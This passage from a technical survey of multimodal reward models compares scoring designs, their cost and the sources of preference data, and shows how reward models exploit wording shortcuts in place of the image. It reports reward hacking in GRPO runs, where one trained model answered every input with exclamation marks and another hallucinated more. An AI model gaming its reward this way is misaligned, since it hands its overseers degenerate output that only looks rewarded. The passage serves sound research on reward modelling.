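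On another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, R1-Reward scored 82.2%, against 64.5% for the earlier discriminative model. Most of its lead came from safety and programming questions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that more training data on these subjects would close the gap. When they trained BaseReward on 2.8 million pairs, it scored 81.5% on safety, compared with 42.9% for the earlier discriminative model, but its programming score stayed at about 50%. They note that their data contained no preferences about code. Neither subject matters much for picture descriptions. In the more relevant categories of VL-RewardBench, R1-Reward was better on hallucinations (85.7% against 78.4%), while the discriminative model was better on general questions (79.8% against about 64%).

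### All candidates in one pass

A discriminative model scores each answer without access to the others, and a pairwise judge can only compare two at a time. Yang and colleagues built a discriminative model that scores any number of answers together. The software joins the image, the prompt and all $N$ answers into one sequence, with a special separator token between answers, and runs the network once. A two-layer head turns the hidden state at the last token of each answer into a score. The loss is the cross-entropy for identifying the best answer:

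$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

If the best of four captions scores 2.0 and the others score 0.5, 0.0 and −1.0, the fraction is $7.39/10.41 = 0.71$ and the loss is 0.34. With two answers, the fraction becomes $e^{r_c}/(e^{r_c}+e^{r_r})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability. Adding a constant to all $N$ scores still leaves the fraction and the loss unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

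The loss does not use the order of the answers below the best one. The team also tried a loss that uses the full ranking, but average accuracy was slightly lower (63.8% against 64.8%).

In this design, an answer's score can reflect the answers before it but not those after it, because a hidden state depends only on earlier tokens. The team shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from favouring those in a particular position.

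Yang and colleagues tested whether joint scoring helps by training a joint and a single scorer on the same 73,000 examples, using two 4-billion-parameter base models. The last three benchmarks in the table come from their paper or cover video. The two marked "best of 4" require the model to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, single | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, single |
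|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of 4) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of 4) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring won on all six benchmarks, by an average of 10.8 points. That gap probably overstates the benefit, because the single scorer built on Molmo2-4B looks unusually weak. The one built on Qwen3-VL-4B scored 24 points higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. With Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring led by only 2.1 points on average, and single scoring won on three benchmarks, all of which compare two answers about images. Joint scoring won both best-of-4 tests with either base model, and best-of-N and guided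 decoding also require choosing among several candidates. When trained on the full set of 436,000 examples, the joint scorer with Molmo2-4B averaged 71.2%.

### What happened when the scores trained a VLM

A reward model's purpose is to train other models, not to be accurate on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of designs in that use. They trained a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, by GRPO with several different rewards on the same questions, all with known answers. The first two benchmarks below consist of open conversations about images, and the third consists of mathematics problems with images.

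| Reward used in training | LLaVA-Wild | WildVision | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 82.3 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Rule: 1 for a matching answer, 0 otherwise | 80.3 | 46.4 | 63.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.7 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| BaseReward | 84.0 | 54.0 | 60.9 |
| Rule, with BaseReward for answers that do not match | 85.0 | 54.0 | 64.3 |

The rule improved the model's mathematics but made it worse at conversation than before training. Both reward models had the reverse effect. BaseReward gave better results than R1-Reward on seven of the nine measures in the full comparison, including both conversation benchmarks. The combination did best or tied for best on all three benchmarks in the table.

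However, the combined reward depends on the arbitrary constant. It is 1 for a matching answer and $\sigma(r)$ for any other. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 become rewards of 0.88 and 0.62, but if the constant were lower by 3, the same two answers would get 0.27 and 0.08. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers therefore varies arbitrarily between prompts. The scheme still worked in this experiment.

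Yang and colleagues used their joint scorer to train Molmo2-4B by GRPO for 500 steps, with four sampled answers for each open-ended prompt. The model's win rate on WildVision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose from 92.4 to 97.0. Its performance on 24 benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers stayed about the same. With a single scorer, the best of four runs reached 55.8% on WildVision, and its LLaVA-Bench score fell to 91.6.

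Two of those four runs ended in reward hacking. In one, the model answered every input with a string of exclamation marks. In the other, the rate of hallucinated answers rose from 39.6% to 52.1%. A third run used a lower learning rate and a much stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. It avoided the worst of these failures but scored lower on WildVision than the untrained model.

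The team attributes the difference to joint scoring, which contrasts the candidates instead of giving each an absolute score. This can't be the full explanation, because GRPO removes the absolute level from both kinds of score. A simpler explanation is that the single scorer ranked answers less accurately, as it did on the benchmarks with this base model. Also, none of the four runs used the same combination of learning rate and penalty as the run with the joint scorer. Single scoring doesn't always cause collapse, since BaseReward also scores answers one at a time and the VLM trained with it improved.

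IXC-2.5-Reward is another single scorer that worked in reinforcement learning. Zang and colleagues used it with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and report better conversation and instruction following, with further gains when they applied best-of-N after training. They trained the scorer without pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. Keeping those pairs raised the trained VLM's scores on open-ended benchmarks, which they attribute to the benchmarks' AI judges favouring long answers.

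There is less evidence for the models that write critiques. Zhang and colleagues used MM-RLHF-Reward in DPO rather than reinforcement learning, giving more weight to preference pairs with a larger score difference. They also used it to rank eight answers sampled from a 7-billion-parameter VLM, then trained the VLM on the resulting pairs. The gains were marginal and far below those from human-ranked answers, but the human-ranked answers came from stronger models, so the reward model was not the only difference.

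### What each candidate costs

Reinforcement learning can wait for a slow scorer, though Zhang and colleagues report that training with R1-Reward spent a substantial part of its time waiting for verdicts. In guided decoding a user is waiting, and the software calls the scorer again for every piece of the answer. The designs differ greatly in the number of runs they need to rank $N$ candidates:

| Design | Runs for $N$ candidates | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | Text to write |
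|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scorer (BaseReward, Skywork-VL Reward, IXC-2.5-Reward) | $N$ | 4 | 8 | none |
| Critique, then score (MM-RLHF-Reward) | $2N$ | 8 | 16 | a critique per candidate |
| Pairwise judge, each pair once (R1-Reward) | $N(N-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 | an analysis per pair |
| Pairwise judge, each pair in both orders (R1-Reward) | $N(N-1)$ | 12 | 56 | an analysis per pair |
| Joint scorer (Yang and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

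Writing an analysis takes more computation than the table shows. A score takes one pass through the network, whereas an analysis of 200 tokens takes about 200 further steps, one after another. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparisons, but it is useful because R1-Reward's verdict can change when the two answers swap places. A knockout tournament would find a winner in $N-1$ comparisons, but one wrong verdict could eliminate the best candidate. When Yang and colleagues showed R1-Reward all four candidates at once, its accuracy on their image benchmark dropped from 58.8% to 40.0%, where guessing would give 25%.

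The joint scorer processes more tokens per run than a single scorer, so the reduction in computation is less than $N$-fold. Suppose the image and prompt take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 300. Scoring four answers separately means processing $4 \times 1{,}300 = 5{,}200$ tokens, while scoring them together means processing $1{,}000 + 4 \times 300 = 2{,}200$, or 2.4 times fewer. Yang and colleagues measured similar results. With four answers about an image, joint scoring was about 2.0 times as fast and needed 2.3 times less computation. For videos, which take up many more tokens, it was up to 3.9 times as fast and needed up to 4.0 times less computation. Their single scorer processed the image again for every answer. Storing the intermediate results for the image and prompt could avoid some of this repetition, so the advantage over a well-optimised single scorer would be smaller.

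For a caption of eight sentences with four candidates for each sentence, a single scorer needs 32 runs and a joint scorer needs 8. A pairwise judge is hardly practical, because it has to write 48 analyses even if it sees each pair only once. The joint scorer takes the least compute, but its scores depend on which candidates it receives together and in what order. The software can use those scores to choose among the four candidates in one run, but not to compare a candidate with one from an earlier run. A single scorer gives the same text the same score every time, so its scores are comparable between runs as long as the image and prompt stay the same.

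## Where do the comparisons come from?

A reward model learns whatever separates the chosen answers in its training data from the rejected ones, whether or not it has to do with quality. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference $Y$ between two such answers into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

The two answers in a pair can differ in real quality ($Y_p$), for example when only one caption gets the number of people right, in superficial patterns that accompany quality ($Y_s$), such as a word that happens to be more common in chosen answers, and in random variation in phrasing ($Y_n$). A reward model that learns $Y_s$ is open to reward hacking, while $Y_n$ only increases the number of pairs it needs. The methods researchers have used to make pairs differ in price and in how much of $Y_s$ gets into the data.

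### People compare answers or correct them

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons to train the model LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers first decided which of two answers had fewer hallucinations, and chose the more helpful one only if there was a tie. One question in the paper asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph shows a parked motorcycle without a rider. One model answers that the rider is a woman, and another points out that the motorcycle is parked. A crowdworker who followed the instructions would choose the second answer.

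The team sampled both answers in each pair from the same model, so the answers were similar in style. The main weakness was the reward model's limited ability to interpret images. It sometimes missed hallucinations during reinforcement learning, so the team also gave it human-written captions of the image. This only works for images that people have already described.

MM-RLHF used human annotators on a much larger scale. Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million and had several large models answer each one. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked them, which produced over 120,000 pairs. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 of them about images took over 1,270 hours. The annotators wrote a correct answer if all the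 answers to a question were bad, and put deliberate errors into one if all were good.

The typical flaw of this method is that a reward model can learn to recognise a strong model's style instead of checking what it wrote. This can happen with MM-RLHF because the same few models answered every question and the chosen answers often came from the stronger ones (Zhihong Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *DT2IT-MRM*).

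For RLHF-V, Yu, Yao and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong passages in an answer instead of ranking answers. Long answers often have different strengths and errors, which makes it hard to pick a winner, and a ranking doesn't supply the correct information, such as the time on a misread clock. If a VLM wrote "a cup, a bowl and a fork" about a kitchen with a knife but no fork, the annotator would change "fork" to "knife", and the original and corrected answers would form a pair. The two answers are otherwise nearly identical, which removes most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$.

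The dataset has only 1,400 prompts. The answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%, so CHAIR would have missed more than half of the errors. Correction also tends to miss omissions, because an object the model left out is usually missing from the corrected answer too.

### Another model supplies the labels

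Lei Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead of human annotators. They collected 82,400 instructions and had at least four models from a pool of 12 respond to each. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and the answer with the higher average rating became the preferred one in each pair. This produced 399,400 pairs and cost $0.004 per instruction, or about $330 in total.

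Suppose GPT-4V scores a kitchen caption 3 for helpfulness, 5 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and scores a livelier caption that invents a fork 5, 3 and 5. Both average 4.33, and the team discarded ties. If the second caption had scored 4 for faithfulness, it would have become the chosen answer. LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers would have rejected it, because their instructions made avoiding hallucinations the first priority.

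GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. This is evidence that its labels are good, but some of the disagreements arose because GPT-4V misread the image. In the human evaluation for RLHF-V, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own answers contained obvious hallucinations.

GPT-4V rated the answers and was also one of the 12 models in the pool. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70, compared with 3.95 for the runner-up. But the ratings contained more than a preference for its own style. When the team trained a VLM by DPO on the actual ratings, its score on a perception test rose from 1,439 to 1,540. Training instead on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer was always marked as better lowered the score to 1,210, and always marking the longest answer as better lowered it to 1,334.

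*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the labelling task easier so that an open model could do it. One VLM generates several answers to the same prompt, using the same settings but different random seeds to keep the style constant. A language model then splits each answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A second VLM answers each question yes or no. An answer's score is minus the number of its claims that the second VLM rejects. If the VLM rejects one claim in the first answer and three in the second, the scores are −1 and −3, and the first answer is chosen.

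People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made this way, compared with 66.7% when the same VLM judged whole answers. After DPO on these pairs, 10.1% of a VLM's image descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 25.7% when the style was not kept constant.

The typical flaw is that omissions aren't penalised, and an answer with fewer claims has fewer that the labeller can reject. The team discarded pairs with very short chosen answers until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word, but an answer still loses no points for leaving out the most important object in the picture.

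### Errors added on purpose

A developer can create a comparison by damaging a good answer, and then knows which version is worse. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) did this with 17,000 existing answers in a dataset called POVID. GPT-4V added plausible objects, changed colours and other attributes, or altered the relations between objects. In one example, the chosen caption describes two men in a small boat, one rowing and the other watching a television. The rejected caption adds fishing poles and has both men watching the television.

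Zhou and colleagues also produced errors by adding noise to the image, which made the model rely more on learned language patterns. After the words "there are a knife and", moderate noise made "fork" more likely than the correct word, "plate".

The supposedly good answers came from LLaVA's training data, which a text-only version of GPT-4 had written from image captions and object positions. Sun and colleagues found that some of these texts did not match their images. Zhihong Zhang and colleagues argue that reward models trained on injected errors generalise poorly because they learn the patterns that distinguish edited text from the original.

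*SugarCrepe* (2023) addresses the same problem in a benchmark where a model must choose between a correct caption and one with a replaced, swapped or added element. A model can reject the false caption without seeing the image if the caption is nonsensical or ungrammatical. In 100 comparisons of captions with a replaced element, a human rater found *SugarCrepe*'s false caption more sensible 29 times and the one from two earlier benchmarks more sensible 11 times, with 60 ties. Preference data contains similar giveaways, which Zichao Li and colleagues call text-only shortcuts in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025).

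### Cleaning the old pairs, and learning from text

Most of these datasets are now raw material for newer ones. For *DT2IT-MRM*, published in April 2026, the team first built 337,000 new pairs designed to avoid the older flaws:

1. For each prompt, the software picks one of six models at random and has it generate all the candidate answers, as in RLAIF-V.
2. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates side by side on six criteria. It also receives a reference answer, so it doesn't have to solve the task on its own.
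3. If all candidates are poor, a model that can see the reference writes a better one. If all are good, the original model answers again from a noisy version of the image.
4. GPT-5.2 scores each candidate again on its own, and only pairs with the same winner both times stay in the dataset.

The team also turned 133,000 human judgements about computer-generated pictures into pairs of answers. Each input shows two pictures and the text they were meant to illustrate, and the two answers are "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and the reverse.

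The team cleaned older datasets, including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and POVID, by having several existing reward models vote on each pair. It flipped the labels that the vote contradicted most strongly. It kept a pair if its own reward model's ranking then matched the label. Otherwise, it had several VLMs vote on the pair with the answers shown in both orders, and discarded ties. After the first round, it used the cleaned data to train a better reward model and repeated the process with further datasets. The final collection has 929,000 pairs.

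When the team added the older datasets to its own 470,000 pairs without cleaning their labels, overall accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 79.4% to 75.5%. With the cleaned versions, it rose slightly instead, to 80.5%. Cleaning by vote can't remove an error that all the voting models share.

The same paper compares datasets of equal size by training a reward model on each:

| Training pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
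|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| New pairs, 50,000 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| New pairs, 83,000 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
| New pairs, 317,000 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

The model trained on MM-RLHF did best on the benchmark drawn from that dataset but scored close to chance on VL-RewardBench. Human labels alone evidently don't guarantee that a reward model will judge answers from other sources accurately. The number of pairs mattered less than how the team had made them, since increasing the new pairs from 50,000 to 317,000 improved the VL-RewardBench score by only two points.

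Zhihong Zhang and colleagues also question some published scores. The original evaluation of R1-Reward always showed the preferred answer first. In their own test, R1-Reward averaged 46.6% over the three categories of VL-RewardBench, not 71.4%, partly because it often repeated itself so much that the software could find no verdict. BaseReward's category scores average 86.1% when weighted by the number of pairs, which doesn't match its overall score of 82.2%. These problems make comparisons between the two models less reliable.

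*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. Each of its 41,000 pairs, 17,000 of them about images, contains one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro score both answers for fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety, and explain each score, so the stronger model's answer isn't automatically preferred. The team discarded pairs on which the two judges disagreed.

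A 7-billion-parameter reward model that learned to write the explanations averaged 71.8% across image, video and audio benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for one that learned only the verdicts. However, pairing a strong model with a weak one brings back the difference in style that *DT2IT-MRM* was designed to avoid.

*MSRL* needs few image pairs because it starts with text, where preference data are plentiful. The reward model first trained on 40,000 text examples with written reasons as a warm-up, then learned by reinforcement learning from 400,000 text-only preferences. It then trained on 20,000 examples in which captions by GPT-5 replaced the pictures or videos, and finally on 20,000 with the actual pictures or videos. With 8 billion parameters, it averaged 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. A model trained only on the multimodal data averaged 66.6%, and one trained without the text stage averaged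 68.8%.

Text training improved some skills more than others. Accuracy on general questions rose from 57.2% to 75.4%, but accuracy on hallucinations rose only from 74.5% to 78.2%. Without *MSRL*'s final stage of training on real images, hallucination accuracy was 74.6%, practically the same as for the model with no text training. The ability to judge whether an answer is relevant and clear seems to carry over from text, while the ability to recognise an invented object seems to depend more on training with images.

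### Changing one word in a caption

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Yueying Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) builds its training pairs from human-written captions of web images. A simple program damages each caption. In a caption about two horses next to a red fence, for example, it might change "red" to "blue". The original counts as the chosen answer, so the pairs need no labels from annotators or a judge model. Building 22,000 pairs takes 10 seconds on one processor core.

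The program makes five kinds of changes, in these proportions in a set of 15,000 pairs:

| Rejected caption | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, number, size or spatial word replaced | 50% | 1.00 |
| Every such word replaced | 15% | 1.00 |
| Ending taken from another image's caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Sentences reordered, about 30% of them dropped | 10% | 0.69 |
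| Caption of another image | 8% | 1.10 |

The image and a caption go through an existing VLM, Qwen3-VL, whose weights stay frozen. The software takes the hidden states $h_t$ of the caption's tokens from a layer $k$ steps below the top layer $N$, averages them, and multiplies the average by a list of trainable weights $w$:

$$s(x,y) = w^{\top}\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t^{(N-k)}$$

Training changes only this linear head. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the head consists of 2,048 numbers. Training a head takes about a thousandth of the compute of training the whole model on the same pairs, not counting the passes through the frozen model that both require.

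The loss is Bradley-Terry, but it compares every original in a batch of $B$ pairs with every damaged caption in it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{B}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_i^{+}-s_j^{-})\big)$$

Here $s_i^{+}$ is the score of an original caption, $s_j^{-}$ is the score of a damaged one, and $\beta = 0.1$ sets the scale. With $B = 8$ there are 64 comparisons, of which 8 pair an original with its own damaged copy and 56 pair an original with a damaged caption of a different image.

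The choice of layer matters more than any training setting the team tried. The best layer was 4 below the top for the model with 2 billion parameters, 6 below for 4 billion, and 12 below for both 8 and 32 billion. With 4 billion parameters, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.5% to 63.3%. Training for twice as long, using four times as many pairs or changing the form of the loss changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points. The last layer may do worse because it specialises in predicting the next token, which would make information about the whole caption easier to extract from earlier layers.

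The team chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, the only step that uses human labels, so VL-RewardBench is the fairer test. The largest head scored 72.4% there, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. That is a strong result for the few resources the method needs, but GPT-4o is an old baseline, and the best trained reward models do better. The 8-billion-parameter reward model from *DT2IT-MRM* scored 83.5% after training on 929,000 labelled pairs.

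### The same number of pairs from RLAIF-V

Yueying Li and colleagues tested whether damaged captions are better training material than carefully made pairs by training 2-billion-parameter models on 15,000 pairs of each kind. VL-RewardBench shares 326 of its 1,247 items with RLAIF-V's training data, so the last column gives accuracy on the other 921.

| Training pairs | What was trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | Without shared items |
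|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word changed | head | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Captions with mixed changes | head | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | head | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | whole model except the visual encoder | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

With a frozen model, training on the damaged captions gave scores 3 to 4 points higher than training on RLAIF-V on Multimodal RewardBench, and 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench. Scores were also higher on hallucinations, which RLAIF-V was made to reduce (76.9% to 78.1%, against 73.7%). The shared items may also help explain why RLAIF-V did so well on VL-RewardBench in the comparison by Zhihong Zhang and colleagues.

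The result does not show that damaged captions are better data in general. They are 2.4 times as long as RLAIF-V's answers, so the head was trained on far more text for the same number of pairs. Each result also comes from a single training run. Most importantly, the frozen model could hardly distinguish RLAIF-V's chosen answers from the rejected ones, with 55% accuracy on held-out pairs. When the team also trained the rest of the language model, RLAIF-V overtook the damaged captions on Multimodal RewardBench and came close on the unshared part of VL-RewardBench. Apparently, a simple head can detect a changed colour word, but detecting the subtler differences in RLAIF-V requires changing the model itself.

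### What the score estimates

Yueying Li and colleagues used a VLM's own captions as the rejected answers, since these can contain mistakes that VLMs really make. They trained a head to prefer the human caption of an image to the model's caption of the same image. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would score 50%. The head had learned to tell human writing from a model's, but models wrote both answers in the benchmark, and the more human-sounding answer was more often the worse one.

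It matters that both answers in a pair have the same author, but that author can be a model. When the chosen answer was the VLM's own caption and the rejected one was a damaged copy of it, the head scored 68.9%, about the same as with human captions.

A mathematical result in the paper explains why the head can learn to prefer correct captions even when some of its labels are wrong. The ideal score of a caption depends on how much more common that caption is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Suppose 80% of the original captions of a scene correctly call the fence red, 20% mistakenly call it blue, and the program always swaps the two words to make the damaged copies. A fifth of the labels are then wrong, but "red" still appears in 80% of the originals and only 20% of the damaged copies, a ratio of 4. For "blue" the ratio is 1/4. Apart from a scale factor, the ideal scores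 are the logarithms of these ratios, 1.39 for "red" and −1.39 for "blue", so the head can learn to prefer "red".

To derive this, let $a$ and $b$ be two combinations of an image and a caption. Let $P$ be the frequency of a combination among the chosen answers and $Q$ its frequency among the rejected ones. If the two sides of a comparison are drawn independently, $a$ beats $b$ with frequency $P(a)Q(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $P(b)Q(a)$. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of wins:

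$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(a)-s(b)]\big) = \frac{P(a)\,Q(b)}{P(a)\,Q(b)+P(b)\,Q(a)}$$

Inverting the logistic function gives

$$\beta\,[s(a)-s(b)] = \log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - \log\frac{P(b)}{Q(b)}$$

One scoring function satisfies this for all pairs at once. Every image is equally common on both sides, so its frequency cancels, leaving the probabilities $p$ and $q$ of a caption $y$ given the image and prompt $x$:

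$$s^{*}(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

This is a log density ratio. Most of the comparisons are between captions of different images, so the constant $C$ is the same for all images, unlike the $c(x)$ that ordinary preference pairs leave undetermined.

The trained heads only approximate this ideal. Of every 64 comparisons, 8 are between a caption and its own damaged copy. These are not independent draws, and they change the optimum. In the example with the fence, they reduce the gap between the two scores from $\log 16$ to $\log 11$. The proof also assumes that every caption can occur on both sides, which is not true of captions from other images. And a head with 2,048 weights can't represent every scoring function. The formula is best read as describing what the training rewards.

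Read that way, it shows how the meaning of the score changes with the denominator $q$:

- If the rejected answers are a VLM's captions, the ratio is high for anything people write more often than the VLM does, including turns of phrase.
- If they are captions of other images, the ratio measures how strongly a caption is associated with this image. "A red fence" and "a blue fence" may then score the same, since both fit a picture of horses in a field. A model trained only on such pairs reached 99% accuracy in training but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% of the untrained model.
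- If they are damaged copies, the topic and the author stay the same, and the ratio depends mostly on the altered facts.

Even with damaged copies, the score reflects only how much an answer differs from a damaged caption, not how wrong it is. That may be why these heads failed to reduce hallucinations when they were used to choose among a VLM's own captions.

The linear head has a formula of its own. With a standard penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights are

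$$w^{*} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*\top}d)\,d\big]$$

where $d$ is the hidden state of a chosen answer minus that of a rejected one. The head points in the direction of the average difference, with more weight on pairs that it still gets wrong. Any regular difference between the two sides can end up in that average, including length. Two thirds of the damaged captions are exactly as long as their originals, but captions of different images vary in length, and they make up most of the comparisons. On the safety and bias questions of Multimodal RewardBench, where length largely decides the result, the head for the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the one for 8 billion scored 18.7%. The smaller model's head favoured short answers and the larger one's favoured long ones, although both had learned from the same kinds of edits.

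The choice of edits also affects which tasks the reward head does well on. The team used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to sort the damaged captions by how much the edits lowered the match. One head was trained on the quarter with the largest drop and another on a quarter with almost no drop. They scored almost the same on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench (60.3% and 59.7%). On VL-RewardBench, the head trained on the large drops did better on hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%) but worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%). CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens, and edits after that point don't affect its score, so the two groups also differ in where the edits occur.

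Rejected answers should contain the errors that the score is meant to penalise. Changing "red" to "blue" in a caption doesn't train a reward head to penalise captions that omit the car turning into the crossing. For that, the training data would need rejected captions with the car left out.

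## Does the reward model look at the image?

Every reward model for images receives the image as input, but a model that has learned text-only shortcuts can score answers without using it. A simple test is to remove the image and see whether accuracy falls. Zichao Li and colleagues did this with three of the datasets described above, and accuracy hardly fell.

### Three datasets, nine tests

The team started from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters, and added a linear scoring head. They trained one reward model on VLFeedback (answers rated by GPT-4V), one on POVID (errors added on purpose) and one on an enlarged version of RLHF-V (errors corrected by people). They held back 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 from each of the other datasets for testing, and made sure that no image appeared in both training and test data. They then tested each reward model on all three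 test sets.

| Trained on | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

On test pairs from their own dataset, the models averaged 91.4%. On pairs from the other two datasets, they averaged 68.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained on POVID made no mistakes on POVID but did no better than a coin toss on RLHF-V. (With 400 pairs, 47.8% is within the sampling error of 50%.)

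Dataset size does not explain the pattern. VLFeedback is by far the largest, but when the team cut it from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two tests fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

The team then repeated the tests on each model's own dataset with the images removed from training, from testing, or from both.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
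|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | |
| no | no | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 |

A model that never received images scored almost as well as one that always received them. The last row is the most informative because those models had images throughout training and could have learned to depend on them, yet they lost only 2.8 points without them.

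Judging from text alone is sometimes reasonable. A reader can often tell without the picture that an answer is confused or off topic, and GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback partly reward helpfulness. But the answers in a POVID pair differ in what they claim about the picture. Nobody can know whether a boat has fishing poles in it without seeing it, so an accuracy of 99.5% without the image must come from something in the wording.

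### What the wording gives away

Zichao Li and colleagues found one such giveaway in POVID. When GPT-4V inserted errors into a correct answer, it often added details that the question had not asked for, such as the fishing poles in the boat caption. A reward model can therefore learn to score answers with unrequested details lower, without learning to check whether those details are true.

If the question is what a man is holding, the chosen answer might be "an umbrella" and the rejected one "an umbrella, while a dog waits beside him". The rule picks the right answer here even if the model ignores the image. But if the dog is real and the short answer is "a newspaper", the same rule picks the wrong one. The team made a similar stress test by slightly rewording both answers of a POVID pair, and neither the ordinary reward model nor the text-only one scored the correct answer higher. This is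 a single constructed case, but it is consistent with the poor results on the other datasets.

Length is a more obvious clue to which answer was chosen. The chosen answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, compared with 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would do worse on RLHF-V, which may partly explain why that transfer failed. But always picking the shorter answer would be right for at most 68.5% of the POVID pairs, so length alone can't explain the 99.5% accuracy. The team also removed pairs from each test set until the chosen answer was the longer one as often as the shorter one, and the text-only models' accuracy dropped only slightly. Balancing length doesn't remove the unrequested details or any other habits of phrasing that nobody has measured.

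Zichao Li and colleagues suggest that a model with access to the image learns the wording instead because models learn easy patterns first, and a phrase is easier to learn than a detail in a picture. As a partial check, they varied the maximum number of pieces the software could cut each image into, since more pieces make small details easier to see. Raising the maximum improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced their dependence on wording.

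Near-perfect accuracy on pairs like those in training is a warning sign. Yueying Li and colleagues trained heads on their damaged captions with 540 combinations of settings, and every one reached at least 99.5% on such pairs. Their heads of the same size scored under 60% on Multimodal RewardBench. Replacing one colour word with another leaves fewer clues in the text than adding a dog, but "a blue banana" still looks wrong without the picture.

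One response is to build cleaner pairs, as Zhihong Zhang and colleagues did by having a single model write all the answers to a prompt. Zichao Li and colleagues changed the training instead, because they consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from the pairs when people may not notice many of them.

### How far the score follows the shortcut

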